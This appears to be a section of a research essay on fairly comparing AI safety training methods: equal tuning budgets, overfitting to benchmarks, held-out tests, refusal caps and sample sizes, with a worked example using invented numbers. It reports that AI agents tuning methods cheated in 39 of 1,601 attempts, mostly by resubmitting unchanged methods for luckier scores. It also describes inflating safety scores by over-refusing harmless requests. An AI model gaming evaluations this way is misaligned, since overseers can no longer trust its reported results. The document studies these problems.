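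A fixed limit on how much a method may reduce usefulness avoids this problem, provided the test is large enough to enforce it. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points did not count as significant. All ten methods they reported lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. A stricter rule would require evidence that any drop is smaller than a stated margin.

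### When tuning teaches the test

More tuning normally makes a comparison fairer, but it can make it less fair if it raises the safety test score without making the model safer. Chen and colleagues tested this with prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that a model is processing. A team of agents tuned methods against a single benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap. The negative figure means the model scored worse than the untrained model.

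A repeat of the experiment used jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training. Each of three eight-agent teams tuned against a different benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

The easiest way to pass such a test is to refuse more requests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that failed this check had closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score, and those that passed had closed 29%. In the most extreme cases, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without this check, equal tuning would reward whichever method raised its score most by refusing more.

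Tuning on several benchmarks at once helped. In the main experiments, the agents had to improve on three to five, and the top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. But further tuning may still have diminishing returns. For two failures, Chen and colleagues tested differently ranked methods in conversations where another AI model tried to provoke the failure. The table gives scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

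| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The top-ranked method did no better on deception than one from the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues tested only a few methods for each failure, so they could not tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed. Either way, a lead on the tuning benchmarks is weak evidence that one good method is safer than another.

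A fair comparison needs at least two sets of safety tests, one for tuning and one held back until all the settings are final. The second set should come from a different source, because a method that had only learned the style of the first set would also do well on new questions in that style. Chen and colleagues used three sets. They chose among the leading methods with an unseen benchmark, which made that benchmark part of the selection, and kept the conversations for the final test.

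### Equal effort in looking for failures

A model looks safer when testers search less hard for its failures. Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model has an independent 2% chance of success. Testers who make five attempts have about a 10% chance of finding a failure, and testers who make 50 have about a 64% chance. This is the best-of-k arithmetic again, applied to the testers' search. If researchers spend a week attacking the baseline and an afternoon attacking their own method, their method may look better for that reason alone.

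The simplest safeguard is to run the same attacks on every method. *Learning What to Forget* asks each question about forgotten material in several wordings, with and without related examples in the prompt, and counts only the answer that reveals the most. Alam and colleagues use a fixed computing budget to retrain every safety-trained image generator on harmless pictures, then measure how much unsafe output returns. Many methods lost much of their protection.

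Testing every safety training method with an identical attack is like comparing deep learning methods at identical settings. One learning rate for the harmless retraining may undo one method's protection and barely affect another's, even if both would fail at their own worst rate. It would be more informative to give the testers the same number of attempts per method and let them adapt the attack to each. Tuned tests have already made some defended language models look much weaker. Ideally, the testers would also not know which method is new.

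Detecting rare failures requires far larger tests. The benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study averaged about 200 examples. A test of that size will find no failures 82% of the time if the model fails once in 1,000 attempts. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20% requires about 200 attempts per method, while the same chance of detecting a difference between 0.1% and 0.2% requires about 23,500. Failures this rare can matter a lot in a model that answers millions of requests a day, but a comparison of ordinary size cannot rank methods by them. Chen and colleagues list better ways of estimating such small probabilities as a direction for future research.

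### A worked comparison

The following example uses invented numbers. A team wants to compare a new method of training a model to refuse harmful requests with an established one. It gives each method 20 trials with randomly chosen settings, and scores every trial on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. It discards any setting that makes the model refuse more than 5% of the harmless requests. For each method, it then picks the remaining setting that lets through the fewest harmful requests.

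The team then trains each method three more times at its chosen setting, with new seeds. It tests these six models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests from a source it did not use for tuning. The table shows the result, along with what the team would have found by taking shortcuts.

| Comparison (invented numbers) | Old: harmful answered | Old: harmless refused | New: harmful answered | New: harmless refused |
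|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trials for old, 20 for new | 14% | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| 20 trials each, no cap on refusals | 5% | 12% | 2% | 31% |
| 20 trials each, with cap | 7% | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| Same settings, new seeds, unseen requests | 9% | 4% | 13% | 5% |

With only three trials for the old method, the new one seems safer by 6 points. The new method also wins when both get 20 trials but the team sets no cap on refusals of harmless requests, because with one of its settings the model refuses nearly a third of them. With equal trials and the cap, the old method is 1 point ahead on the tuning requests and 4 points ahead on the unseen ones. Both methods do worse on unseen requests, the new one by more, partly because of the selection effect and partly because the team chose settings that suited the tuning requests.

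Three seeds are too few to conclude that the old method is better. Suppose the old method's three final models answered 8%, 9% and 10% of the harmful requests, and the new method's three answered 11%, 13% and 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the old method's lead runs from just below 0 to about 8 points. This rules out the 6-point advantage that the new method appeared to have, but the two methods could still be equal. With six seeds per method and the same averages and spread, the interval would be about 2 to 6 points, and the old method's lead would be statistically significant. The interval covers only variation between seeds, so a different sample of requests or a new search could still change the result.

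The comparison takes 46 training runs, 40 for tuning and six for the final test. Doubling the number of seeds raises this to 52. Running the original comparison on every combination of two models and two training datasets takes 184 runs, and running the whole search three times, to see how much the choice of settings varies, takes 138. The comparison is feasible for small models. Each run in Chen and colleagues' main experiments took about half an hour on one GPU, so 46 such runs would take about 23 GPU-hours.

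For larger models, the team could stop weak trials early. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings of DPO settings were informative after 20% to 30% of training. If the team stopped 15 of each method's 20 trials at 30%, the comparison would take as much compute as 25 full runs instead of 46. Their finding was about conversation quality, so the team would first need to check that early safety scores are equally informative.

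Testing adds to the cost. A full evaluation cost $180 in *Learning What to Forget*. At that price, testing all 46 models would cost about $8,300, and testing only the final six would cost about $1,100. Before choosing the cheaper plan, the team could compare its tuning score with the full evaluation on a few trials from each method.

### If a developer can afford only a few trials

A developer training a very large model might object that 20 trials are unrealistic. If it can run only three, it should use the method that does best after three trials, and a ranking based on longer searches could mislead it.

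This is a good reason to report results for small budgets, but not to give the methods different budgets. In the invented example, the old method let through 14% of harmful requests after three trials. Suppose the new method typically lets through 10% after three trials. The new method would then be the better choice for the large developer, while the two would perform about equally for a team that can run 20 trials. Publishing only one of these results would mislead some readers.

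The team can use the formulas for the expected best score to estimate results for smaller budgets from the 20 trials it has already run. A trial that breaks the cap on refusals still uses part of the budget, so it needs a score too. The team could give it the starting model's score, because a developer whose trials all break the cap can keep that model. A method with many settings that break the cap would then do badly at small budgets, as it should.

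A large developer also doesn't choose its few trials at random. It can search widely on a small model and then adjust only one or two settings on the large one. *Learning What to Forget* did this with 50 trials on the small model and five learning rates on the large one. The most relevant score for such a developer is therefore the one a method reaches after a long search on a small model and a short one on a larger model. This approach works only if good settings transfer between sizes, and for DPO they often did not. A safety method whose best settings stay the same as models grow has a practical advantage that a comparison at a single size would miss.

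### AI agents as tuners

AI agents could make it much easier to tune methods equally. Chen and colleagues compared methods developed by agents against ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, but the agents and the people had very different budgets.

| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Who worked on each failure | five agents in parallel | about four ideas on average |
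| Time | up to 48 hours per failure | up to 8 hours per idea |
| Methods scored per failure | about 150 | about four, with three seeds each |
| Could they revise after seeing scores? | yes | no |
| Cost per hour | about $4 per agent | $150 per person |

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But with 150 attempts against people's four, the agents would have won about 97% of the time even if every attempt on both sides had been equally good. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150, and they don't present the result as a direct comparison.

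Which side had the larger budget depends on how one measures it. The human researchers had far fewer trials than the AI agents but more money. A single human idea could cost $1,200 in wages, while a full search by five agents cost at most $960 in AI model fees.

A second experiment was closer to an equal-budget comparison. Chen and colleagues ran 30 new searches in which the agents started from a human idea, and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that much of the agents' original advantage came from being able to test and revise. The experiment doesn't show how good the human ideas would be after tuning alone, because the agents could abandon them after a fair try.

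That freedom would be a problem in a comparison of methods, because an agent asked to tune one safety method could turn it into another. On jailbreaks, teams of agents that started from five different human ideas lost their extra variety within about 20 attempts as they converged on one family of methods. A fair comparison should therefore let agents change only hyperparameters from a list fixed in advance, as in the tuning-only test by Zhong and colleagues.

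Agents can also exploit chance by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these involved this tactic. One such resubmission reached the top three in its ranking. Testing the final choice with new seeds removes most of the benefit.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would lead to false confidence. If an agent misunderstands how to run an older method, it may run that method badly in every trial, and repeating the search with the same agent would not reveal the mistake. People make such errors too, as the poor implementation of the contrastive loss showed. The developers of each method could check the agent's code and search ranges before the comparison starts.

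One clear advantage of agents is that they can log every trial, whereas people leave most of their tuning unrecorded. A team could give each method the same number of trials and publish the full logs. It would still need to run several searches per method. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' working environment to see which ones mattered, results varied more between repeated searches under the same conditions than between conditions.
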